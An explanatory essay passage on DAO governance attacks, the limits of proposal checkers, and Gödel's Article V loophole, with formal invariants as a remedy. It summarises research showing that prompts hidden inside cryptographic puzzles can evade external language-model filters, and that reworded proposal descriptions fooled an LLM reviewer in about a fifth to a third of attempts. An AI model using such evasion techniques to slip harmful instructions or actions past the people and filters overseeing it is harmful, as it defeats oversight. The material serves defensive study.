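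Tornado Cash's rules required a proposal to have the right form and enough votes. They didn't require it to match the earlier proposal, or its code to stay the same after the vote. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on DAOs, identifies the general weakness as the lack of any guarantee that a proposal's description matches its code.

Publishing the code doesn't solve this. *Demystifying the DAO Governance Process* (2024) examined about 120,000 addresses of programs that proposals call, and the code at 99% of them was public, but few voters read it. In *be careful what you vote for*, the blogger dshr (2023) compares voters to Californians voting on ballot propositions, who read a summary but vote on changes to the law. Even experts find it hard to work out exactly what a law or a program will do in every case.

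### Misleading descriptions and unrepresentative votes

At Tornado Cash, the members themselves voted for the proposal because its description had misled them. Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) define this failure formally in *Mind the Gap*. For a proposal with description *d* and program *p*, φ(*d*) is what a voter reading the description would expect to happen, and ψ(*p*) is what happens when the program runs. The proposal is deceptive, or at least careless, if φ(*d*) and ψ(*p*) are inconsistent. A computer can often find ψ(*p*) by running the program, but finding φ(*d*) means interpreting ordinary language, which raises the same translation problem as formalizing a policy.

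Beanstalk's description was also misleading, but an honest one wouldn't have prevented the attack, because the attacker's own votes decided the outcome. The process failed because valid votes didn't represent the members.

BonkDAO, which managed the funds of a joke currency, lost over $21 million in this way in July 2026. The proposal was billed as a new model of governance, but its short list of actions openly included sending 4.4 trillion tokens to an outside address. A single address cast enough votes to reach the quorum (the minimum turnout), and only six others voted. Protos' *Single address votes 99.9% to drain BONK treasury of $21M* quotes one commentator who asked, "isn't this just a functioning DAO?" It was functioning according to its written rules, but those rules relied on the number of votes to show what members wanted, and in this case the number was poor evidence of that.

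The two failures need different remedies. Comparing a proposal's description with its code would have done little to protect Beanstalk, where the attacker could pass a proposal alone. Rules about who may vote wouldn't have protected Tornado Cash, because its real members approved the proposal.

### Why no program can catch every harmful proposal

A program that reads each proposal's code and blocks the harmful ones cannot be right about every proposal. This follows from a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951, which concerns what programs do rather than how their code is written. If some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no checker can correctly decide, for every program, whether it behaves that way.

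Suppose somebody builds a perfect checker that labels every program "safe" or "harmful". Someone else can then write a proposal that contains a copy of the checker and runs it on the proposal itself. The proposal empties the treasury if the result is "safe" and does nothing if the result is "harmful". The label is wrong either way, so a perfect checker can't exist.

The theorem applies to programs that can run for any length of time. Blockchains limit how much work one transaction can do, so every run ends. A computer could in principle try every possible situation, but there are far too many to try in practice, because a program's effect can depend on prices, balances and other programs. The theorem still allows checkers that are right about most programs, or that sometimes return "unknown", as Amazon's Zelkova does.

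Even a perfect analysis of the code would miss some harmful proposals, because sending $1 million to a new address is the same operation whether the address belongs to a charity or a thief. Telling the two apart requires knowing who owns the address and what the members agreed to, and the program may contain neither fact.

### Three ways around the theorem

The first option is to restrict what a proposal can express. Cardano's parameter updates and the Cedar language both work this way. A DAO could accept only proposals that pay listed recipients, up to a monthly limit. Beanstalk's attacker couldn't have taken the deposits through such a proposal. But members also need to repair unforeseen faults, and a restricted proposal may not be able to express the repair. They then need another route for other changes, and an attacker can try to use that route. Cardano's software upgrades, for example,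 bypass the guardrails script.

A DAO can also simulate a proposal by running it on a copy of the blockchain and recording what it does. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because a simulation covers one run, not every possible run. Cai and colleagues' simulator starts from the blockchain's state just after somebody submits a proposal. It recreates votes from past voters, moves the clock forward and carries out the proposal. It worked for 89.3% of 10,190 past proposals. Many of the failures involved outside data or unusual voting rules.

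A simulation shows only what would happen under the conditions it starts from. If a payment depends on a market price, the real amount may differ from the simulated one. A simulation can also end before the harm occurs. The Tornado Cash attacker used the extra function only after the vote, so a simulation that stopped once the proposal had taken effect might have shown nothing alarming.

The strictest option is to reject every proposal that nobody can prove safe. This would stop even the self-checking program described above, because no valid proof of its safety could exist if it were harmful. But it would also stop harmless proposals that are hard to analyse, and someone would still have to define "safe". It would also take a lot of expert time. Ronghui Gu, co-founder of the auditing firm CertiK, told Fortune (2023) that auditing every proposal is necessary but slow and expensive, and that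 the industry wasn't doing it. A formal proof would usually take even more work than an audit, and an urgent repair would have to wait for it.

A milder version of this rule rejects any proposal whose code isn't public. In 2026, someone submitted a proposal to Tornado Cash, describing it as a new fee structure. Researchers at L2BEAT, a group that monitors blockchain projects, flagged it because it pointed to unpublished code, according to Protos' *Tornado Cash DAO faces ‘malicious’ governance attack, researchers warn*. Another researcher concluded that it would hand the DAO's powers to an address that closely resembled the real one. The rule would have stopped this proposal automatically, and it would probably have blocked fairly few others, since only about 1% of the addresses in the 2024 study had unpublished code.

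### Filters outside the model they guard

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove a different kind of limit, for filters on language models. Their main result is that some models have harmful prompts that no filter can distinguish from innocent ones if it reads each prompt before the model does and its builders can test prompts on the model but can't see inside it.

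The proof depends on the model using more computing power than the filter. Cryptographers have designed puzzles that are quick to make but take a known amount of computation to solve. An attacker can lock a harmful instruction inside one. The model does enough computation to solve the puzzle, but the filter doesn't, so the prompt looks ordinary to the filter.

The result rests on several assumptions:

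- Puzzles of this kind exist. Many cryptographers expect that they do, but nobody has proved it.
- The filter runs much faster than the model. Ball and colleagues argue that people with an equally powerful filter could use it in place of the model, and would then have to ask what keeps the filter safe.
- Innocent prompts are varied enough that a hidden message doesn't stand out.
- The filter has to accept nearly all innocent prompts, since otherwise it could simply reject everything.

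A second result shows that a filter checking the model's answers cannot distinguish some harmful answers from harmless ones, even if it does more computation than the model. The proof assumes that the harm is hard to calculate, as it might be for a complex business plan whose consequences only appear later.

Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe. This follows if "safe" means guaranteed safe, because no method of building such filters works for every model. But a filter that stops nine out of ten careless attackers is still worth having. The proofs use models designed to find and follow hidden instructions, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that these models are contrived. The theorems don't estimate how many real attacks would succeed, and they don't rule out methods that examine the inside of the model.

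The assumption about varied prompts also shows why restricted languages help. A proposal limited to one number between 0.1 and 0.3 has very little room for a hidden message. Unlike the filters in the main theorem, DAOs can also run a proposal's program in full before anyone votes, which gives them a further advantage.

### Delays and vetoes

Many DAOs wait between approving a proposal and carrying it out. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examined 48 large DAOs selected in May 2024. In 24 of them, votes took place on the blockchain and approved proposals normally ran without anyone's permission. Nine of these had no delay after approval, and the others waited one to three days. In the other 24 DAOs, trusted people carried out the result and could refuse to do so.

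A delay helps only if someone uses it to intervene. In August 2026 the cryptocurrency exchange Binance reported that its monitoring had spotted a suspicious proposal less than 48 hours before it could take effect. *Binance Security Team Intervenes To Halt Potentially Malicious DAO Governance Proposal Threat* (Faridi, 2026) puts the value of the threatened treasury at about $1.2 million. The account is Binance's own, but it shows how even a short delay can give outsiders time to step in. BonkDAO's proposal was open to the public for a week, and nobody stopped it. Delays also slow urgent repairs.

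If nobody can cancel a proposal, the last resort may be to stop the whole network. In 2026 someone bought $20,200 worth of tokens on Neutron, a blockchain that was winding down, and won a vote that gave them control of applications holding $9.5 million. The attacker stole $1.8 million before operators halted Neutron and then Cosmos Hub, a connected network, according to White's *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack*. The halt saved most of the money but left all Cosmos Hub users unable to use the network for about a day.

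A veto is less drastic. Eleven of the 24 DAOs with votes on the blockchain gave a person or group the power to cancel proposals. Pahari and colleagues also reviewed ten attacks in which someone acquired enough votes to try to pass a harmful proposal. Five failed, and in each of those a trusted party could veto the proposal or refuse to carry it out. In one of the five successful attacks, on Yuan Finance, a party with veto power didn't use it. Ten cases are too few to give a reliable success rate, but they suggest that vetoes work when the people who hold them are attentive.

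The lending service Compound had no vetoer in July 2024, when a disputed proposal passed by fewer than 50,000 votes out of more than 1.3 million. Its members appointed one afterwards. Three of the 48 DAOs also extend voting by two days if a proposal reaches its quorum near the end, which makes it harder to swing a vote by surprise at the last minute.

The drawback of a veto is that a few people can overrule everyone else. At Venus, the vetoer cancelled a proposal to take control of the treasury even though most votes supported it. That protected the money, but the same power could block a proposal that the members really wanted. Still, people who can only cancel proposals can do less damage than people who control the whole treasury, as Beanstalk's nine keyholders did.

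### AI review of proposals

Cai and colleagues combine simulation with a language model. The simulator lists the actions a proposal would take, and the model looks for words in the description that justify each one. If it finds none for an action, the system flags the proposal. For risky actions such as payments or changes of ownership, the description has to include an address, an amount or a specific operation. A vague remark that responsibilities may change "as needed" doesn't count.

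Going through the actions one by one makes a large difference. Cai and colleagues tested it on 144 proposals against a single overall question about whether the program did anything malicious or hidden. These are the results for five of the eight models, without the stricter rule for risky actions:

| Model | Mismatches caught, overall question | Mismatches caught, action by action | Flags that were right, overall question | Flags that were right, action by action |
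|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.6% | 83.0% | 61.2% | 83.9% |
| GPT-5.6 | 64.8% | 92.0% | 70.4% | 76.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.4% | 93.7% | 72.9% | 78.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 35.1% | 85.7% | 79.0% | 81.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 54.0% | 92.0% | 75.9% | 62.0% |

A newer model didn't always do better. With the overall question, Claude Fable 5 caught fewer mismatches than GPT-4o, which is two years older.

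The full system caught 98.3% of the mismatches in a larger set of 3,864 proposals, and 81.7% of its flags were correct. Two experts had labelled 893 of the proposals as mismatched, so the system missed about 15 and raised about 200 false alarms. It passed roughly 93% of the acceptable proposals, a far higher recall than Amazon's service, though the tasks are very different. Checking a proposal costs about eight cents.

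Those results come mostly from proposals that weren't written to fool this particular system. To test it against ones that were, Cai and colleagues had a language model rewrite the descriptions of 84 malicious proposals without changing what the proposals did. About 20% of attempts succeeded when the model was given the published method, and about 30% when it was given the filter's exact instructions. The filter is probably easier to beat than these figures suggest. An attempt that got past the filter still counted as a failure if the new description revealed the recipient or the amount to a simulated voter, and real voters may read less carefully. A patient attacker could also try many wordings in private before submitting one.

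Cai and colleagues therefore recommend using the system to choose which proposals people should examine, not to approve proposals automatically. Most flagged proposals will probably be careless rather than malicious. Among more than 10,000 past proposals, the researchers found 69 that were clearly malicious and 475 that were irresponsible, often because the description left out something important. Asking for a better description would resolve many of the irresponsible ones. To stop a malicious proposal, reviewers need enough time before its program runs and someone with the power to block it.

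## The United States Constitution: lawful amendments that end in dictatorship

A single round of voting caused the damage at Beanstalk and Tornado Cash. A series of amendments can do as much harm, even if each one is valid under the rules in force at the time. The best-known example is hypothetical. In 1947 the logician Kurt Gödel claimed that somebody could legally turn the United States into a dictatorship. According to one popular theory, he had noticed that the Constitution's amendment rule can be used to amend itself.

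### The citizenship hearing

Gödel, an Austrian who had emigrated in 1940, worked at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. His citizenship hearing took place in Trenton, New Jersey, on 5 December 1947, with Albert Einstein and the economist Oskar Morgenstern as his witnesses.

According to *Oskar Morgenstern's account of Kurt Gödel's naturalisation* (1971), Gödel spent months preparing and found "some inner contradictions" in the Constitution that would let somebody set up a Fascist regime legally. Morgenstern doubted it, and he and another friend advised Gödel not to bring it up. At the hearing, the judge asked what kind of government Austria had had, and Gödel replied that it had been a republic whose constitution allowed it to become a dictatorship. The judge said this couldn't happen in America. Gödel answered that it could and that he could prove it, but the judge cut him off.

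This is the only first-hand account, and Morgenstern dictated it from memory 24 years later. Gödel's biographer had searched for it without success before Jeffrey Kegler recognised it on the Institute's website in 2008. Kegler concludes that the livelier dialogue in Gödel's *Collected Works* is invented. The date, the place and the people present are well established, and Morgenstern's diary also mentions conversations with Gödel about the supposed flaw. But Morgenstern did not explain the flaw in either the diary or the 1971 account, and nobody has found an explanation in Gödel's letters, so every theory about it is conjecture.

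### An amendment rule that can amend itself

Guerra-Pujol (2013), in *Gödel's Loophole*, argues that the flaw was in Article V, which sets out how to amend the Constitution. Two thirds of each house of Congress, or a convention called for by the states, can propose an amendment, and three quarters of the states have to ratify it. Article V protected the slave trade from amendment until 1808, and it still protects each state's equal vote in the Senate unless that state consents to lose it. It has no similar protection for the amendment procedure, so an amendment can change that procedure too.

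Congress and the states could therefore use Article V to replace its amendment procedure with an easier one. In Guerra-Pujol's example, a simple majority of the House could propose an amendment and a simple majority of the Senate could ratify it. A president with a compliant Congress could then obtain one amendment that allowed rule by decree and another that prevented anyone from reversing the first.

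An amendment that makes Article V easier to use can pass even when one installing a dictator could not, because the two can have different supporters. Guerra-Pujol cites two legal scholars who want to make Article V less onerous for ordinary reasons. If their reforms passed, a much smaller group might later use the new procedure for something the reforms' supporters would never have backed.

Guerra-Pujol's precedent is Germany in 1933. The Weimar constitution let parliament amend it by a two-thirds vote, and parliament used that power to pass the Enabling Act, which allowed Hitler to rule by decree. The precedent shows that a vote under an amendment rule can end a democracy. But parliament didn't have to lower the threshold first, and the Nazis had already arrested or driven out the Communist deputies.

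This may not have been Gödel's argument. Guerra-Pujol relies on the importance of self-reference in Gödel's mathematics, which makes the theory attractive but isn't evidence about the hearing. Kegler thinks most theories ignore Austria, where Engelbert Dollfuss took dictatorial powers in 1933, while Gödel lived there. Mark Dominus, on his blog The Universe of Discourse, sees no particular reason to believe a similar theory by the philosopher Peter Suber. The word "contradictions" also fits the theory badly, since a rule that permits its own replacement doesn't contradict itself. However, the word may be Morgenstern's and not Gödel's.

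### The model in Isabelle/HOL

The argument from Article V can be tested without knowing what Gödel had in mind. In *Modelling the US Constitution to establish constitutional dictatorship*, Zahoransky and Benzmüller (2020) wrote a version of it in Isabelle/HOL, a proof-checking program like Lean. HOL stands for higher-order logic, which allows statements about other statements, such as "every ratified amendment is true".

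The model has three institutions (Congress, the President and the courts) and three powers (legislative, executive and judicial). Each power belongs to exactly one institution at any moment. A dictatorship exists when one institution holds all three powers.

Time consists of the moments *t*₁, *t*₂ and *t*₃. An amendment is a statement that may be true at one moment and false at another. At *t*₁, these rules apply:

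- Nobody can propose an amendment without the support of the legislature.
- Nobody can propose an amendment that takes away the states' votes in the Senate.
- If somebody has proposed an amendment and it has enough support, its ratification follows at the next moment.
- Once ratified, an amendment is true.

The first amendment, at *t*₁, is meant to end the protection of the states' votes. The powers are still separate at *t*₂, when Congress proposes a second amendment that gives all three powers to the President. This second amendment takes effect at *t*₃. Isabelle confirmed that the assumptions rule out a dictatorship at *t*₁ and *t*₂ and imply one at *t*₃. A companion tool, Nitpick, found a situation in which all the assumptions hold, so the proof doesn't rely on a contradiction among them.

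Zahoransky and Benzmüller added a dummy fourth moment to their model to prevent a contradiction. If *t*₃ were the last moment, any statement about "the next moment" would be vacuously true there, including that every amendment has been ratified. Since only proposed amendments can be ratified, every amendment would then have to count as proposed at *t*₃, and the model would contradict itself if any did not.

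### What the proof depends on

The theorem shows only that a dictatorship follows if both amendments have enough support and the protection of the states' votes lapses after the first passes. People chose both amendments in advance, so the software checked a known route to dictatorship rather than discovering one.

The first amendment doesn't remove the protection by itself. In ordinary logic, adding a statement never cancels an earlier one, so Zahoransky and Benzmüller couldn't just add "the protection is repealed". They tried two substitutes. The first requires somebody to propose an amendment that takes away the states' votes, which is more than a repeal should do. The second is the statement that a proposed amendment either preserves the votes or doesn't, which is always true. They kept both as illustrations, but removed the protection by leaving it out of the assumptions for *t*₂. The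 repeal, the central legal step in the argument, is therefore the modellers' decision and not a result of the proof.

The model also treats support as either present or absent, with no two-thirds or three-quarters majorities, and it leaves out the states' vote. It therefore can't represent Guerra-Pujol's main example, in which the first amendment lowers the majority needed for the second.

The need for two steps depends on how one reads the Senate clause. Zahoransky and Benzmüller assume that giving all power to the President deprives the states of their votes. But an amendment could leave every state with two votes in a Senate that had no power. If that preserved their "equal Suffrage", the clause wouldn't forbid it, and a single amendment would be enough.

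The model's definition of dictatorship is also narrow. *Constitutional Dictatorship*, by Levinson and Balkin, uses the term whenever a person or institution can make binding decisions and apply them without timely legal checks. A president who ruled by decree while the courts handled only divorces would meet that definition but not the model's, because the courts would still hold the judicial power.

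Isabelle can't check any of these choices against the Constitution. The paper cites the Twenty-seventh Amendment, which concerns congressional pay, instead of the Seventeenth as the source of the states' two votes in the Senate. This error doesn't affect the proof, because the proof never refers to the Constitution's text.

### Ten points at a time

The effect of lowering the threshold is easier to see with numbers. Suppose an organisation has 100 members, and an amendment needs 75 votes. A filter allows any amendment that lowers this threshold by no more than ten votes. Fifteen members want control:

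| Amendment | New threshold | Votes needed to pass it | Allies the fifteen need |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 65 | 75 | 60 |
| Second | 55 | 65 | 50 |
| Third | 45 | 55 | 40 |
| Fourth | 35 | 45 | 30 |
| Fifth | 25 | 35 | 20 |
| Sixth | 15 | 25 | 10 |

Every amendment complies with the filter's limit when checked on its own. After the sixth, the fifteen can change any rule without help. The other 85 could still reverse the changes, so the fifteen would have to act quickly. They could immediately raise the threshold to 100 votes, because the filter restricts only reductions. Any one of them could then block a reversal.

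AWS's check for new access also compares each version only with the last, but if no version grants more access than the one before it, the latest can't grant more than the first. A limit of "at most ten votes lower" per change doesn't keep the total reduction to ten, because two permitted reductions can add up to twenty.

Voters might stop the slide themselves. *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (2025) studies which voting rules are self-maintaining, meaning that their users wouldn't vote to replace them. If members expect each person to support future proposals independently and with the same probability, simple majority is the only self-maintaining rule. On that assumption, members have a reason to give up the 75-vote threshold but not to go below a majority. However, real members have different expectations, and the fifteen know which proposals they will make next.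 They also need fewer allies each time, so they can continue without the members who begin to worry.

Blockchain organisations face this problem in practice. Talmon and Elem warn that Cardano's voters can change the conditions for approving later changes, which risks "capture via iterative rule changes". They list proofs of safety for such systems as an open question.

### Inductive invariants

Checking every possible sequence of amendments is impossible, since there is no limit to how many there could be. Formal verification has a way around this, called an inductive invariant. It is a property *I* of the rules that satisfies two conditions:

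1. *I* is true of the rules at the start.
2. If *I* is true of the rules and the filter permits a change, *I* is still true after the change.

Together these conditions cover sequences of any length. If some sequence broke *I*, one of its changes would have to be the first to break it. *I* would have been true just before that change, so the second condition rules the change out.

For the organisation, let *q* be the threshold and let *I* be *q* ≥ 60. The starting threshold of 75 satisfies *I*. The old filter fails the second condition because it would permit a change from 65 to 55. If the filter also rejects any new threshold below 60, both conditions hold, and no series of permitted amendments can take the threshold below 60.

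A property can be true of every situation that could arise and still fail the second condition. Suppose the organisation also has an emergency threshold, *e* = 70, which nobody can change, and the board may replace *q* with *e* in a crisis. *q* still can't fall below 60. But a solver searching for a violation of the second condition returns *q* = 75 and *e* = 20, which satisfies *q* ≥ 60 but would let a crisis lower *q* to 20. This situation could never occur, but *I* doesn't exclude it because *I* places no restriction on *e*. Strengthening the invariant to "*q* ≥ 60 and *e* = 70" satisfies both conditions.

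In the Isabelle model, a natural candidate for a fixed constraint is "no institution holds all three powers". It is true at *t*₁, but the model's second amendment breaks it, so the Constitution as modelled doesn't preserve it. A filter could refuse every amendment that breaks it, provided no amendment could remove the filter.

### What the invariant has to cover

An invariant protects only what it specifies. The organisation could keep a threshold of 60% and expel 80 of its 100 members, leaving 20, of whom twelve could change anything. Dominus, whom Guerra-Pujol quotes, suggested something similar for the United States. Congress could admit 150 tiny new states, making 200 in all, without violating an invariant that fixes the three-quarters rule. The new states would then make up three quarters of the total and could ratify any amendment Congress proposed without the agreement of any old state.

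Proposals also must not be able to change the invariant or the program that checks it. Suppose the minimum of 60 is stored in a settings file, and somebody proposes changing it to 20. The proposal leaves *q* at 75, so it passes the filter. Ordinary amendments can then lower *q* to 20. The invariant therefore has to include the minimum and the identity of the program that enforces it. Cardano doesn't fix either permanently, since 65% of the active voting stake can amend its constitution or replace its guardrails script.

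Even then, the guarantee covers only changes that go through the filter. The people who run the computers could install different software, just as an army could ignore a constitution.

### Can a rule be beyond amendment?

Some constitutions try to make certain rules permanent. Article 79(3) of Germany's constitution, often called the eternity clause, forbids amendments that affect the principles in Articles 1 and 20, including human dignity, democracy and the federal system. Like Article V's Senate clause, it doesn't explicitly forbid its own repeal. Read literally, both clauses allow the two-step route, in which one amendment repeals the protection and a second changes what it protected. A court could still hold that each clause implicitly protects itself, because otherwise it would prohibit very little.

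US law doesn't settle the question. Pozen and Schmidt (2021), in *The Puzzles and Possibilities of Article V*, find that the wording of Article V and the law around it leave many basic puzzles without a definite answer, even though the Supreme Court once declared the article unambiguous.

Guerra-Pujol argues that two amendments could remove even a clause that explicitly protects itself. This is logically wrong, because the first amendment would have to repeal the clause, which the clause forbids, and a program enforcing it would reject that amendment. But he is right that such a clause can't enforce itself. The Articles of Confederation, America's first constitution, required every state legislature to agree to any change, but the Constitution of 1787 took effect once nine of the thirteen states had ratified it.

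The legal philosopher Alf Ross raised a different objection in 1969. Suppose people use an amendment rule to replace that same rule with an incompatible one. The new rule gets its authority from the old rule but also contradicts it, and no valid argument has a conclusion that contradicts its premises. Ross concluded that the amendment rule can't authorise its own replacement. He argued that an unwritten higher rule must require people to obey the existing procedure until it produces a successor, and that nobody can legally amend this higher rule.

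Putting dates on the rules removes the contradiction, because the old rule is in force at *t*₁ and the new one at *t*₂. Similarly, in the Isabelle model, the protection of the states' votes is present at one moment and absent at the next.

*The Paradox of Self-Amendment* (Suber, 1990) takes the paradox seriously but rejects Ross's conclusion. First Things' *The Paradox of Constitutional Amendment* quotes Suber's dilemma: if rules of change can change themselves, they produce a paradox, and if they can't and there is no higher rule, they are immutable. Suber answers that a change is law if officials and citizens accept it, even without a logically valid derivation from an older law. Acceptance also explains how the Constitution could replace the Articles of Confederation without the consent the Articles required.

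### Fixed or revisable constraints

The case for fixing some constraints is strongest when a temporary majority could take away everyone else's means of resisting it. Huq and Ginsburg (2018), in *How to Lose a Constitutional Democracy*, distinguish sudden collapse from gradual erosion, in which a government weakens elections, rights and the courts bit by bit. People may not notice the erosion until it is hard to reverse. A fixed rule gives them a definite point at which to object, before the remaining steps become easier.

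The case for keeping constraints revisable is that the people who write them make mistakes, including moral ones. Article V originally protected two things, one of which was the slave trade. In 1861 Congress proposed the Corwin Amendment, which would have barred any later amendment allowing Congress to abolish slavery in the states. If the states had ratified it and treated it as binding, the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery in 1865, would have been unconstitutional.

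Making a constitution too hard to amend is also dangerous. The Globalist's *The U.S. Constitution as a Global Security Risk* (2026) lists the difficulty of amending the Constitution as a risk, along with the extra weight given to rural populations. The states' equal votes in the Senate contribute to that imbalance, and they are the one arrangement that Article V still protects. People who can't correct a rule legally may also start to ignore it, which may weaken the authority of the other rules.

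The best candidates for permanent protection are probably the rules that keep correction possible. Talmon and Elem would like to prove, among other properties, that at least one body in Cardano can always propose amendments. A similar invariant could guarantee that members can always reverse a change with no more votes than it took to pass it. That would have stopped the fifteen from raising the threshold to 100 after taking control, without tying later members to anyone's views on taxes or spending.

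Other constraints could be revisable only through a slower process, such as two votes with an election between them. People would then have time to notice an attempted takeover and could still fix a badly written constraint. The invariant would also have to protect the delay, because otherwise an ordinary amendment could abolish it first.
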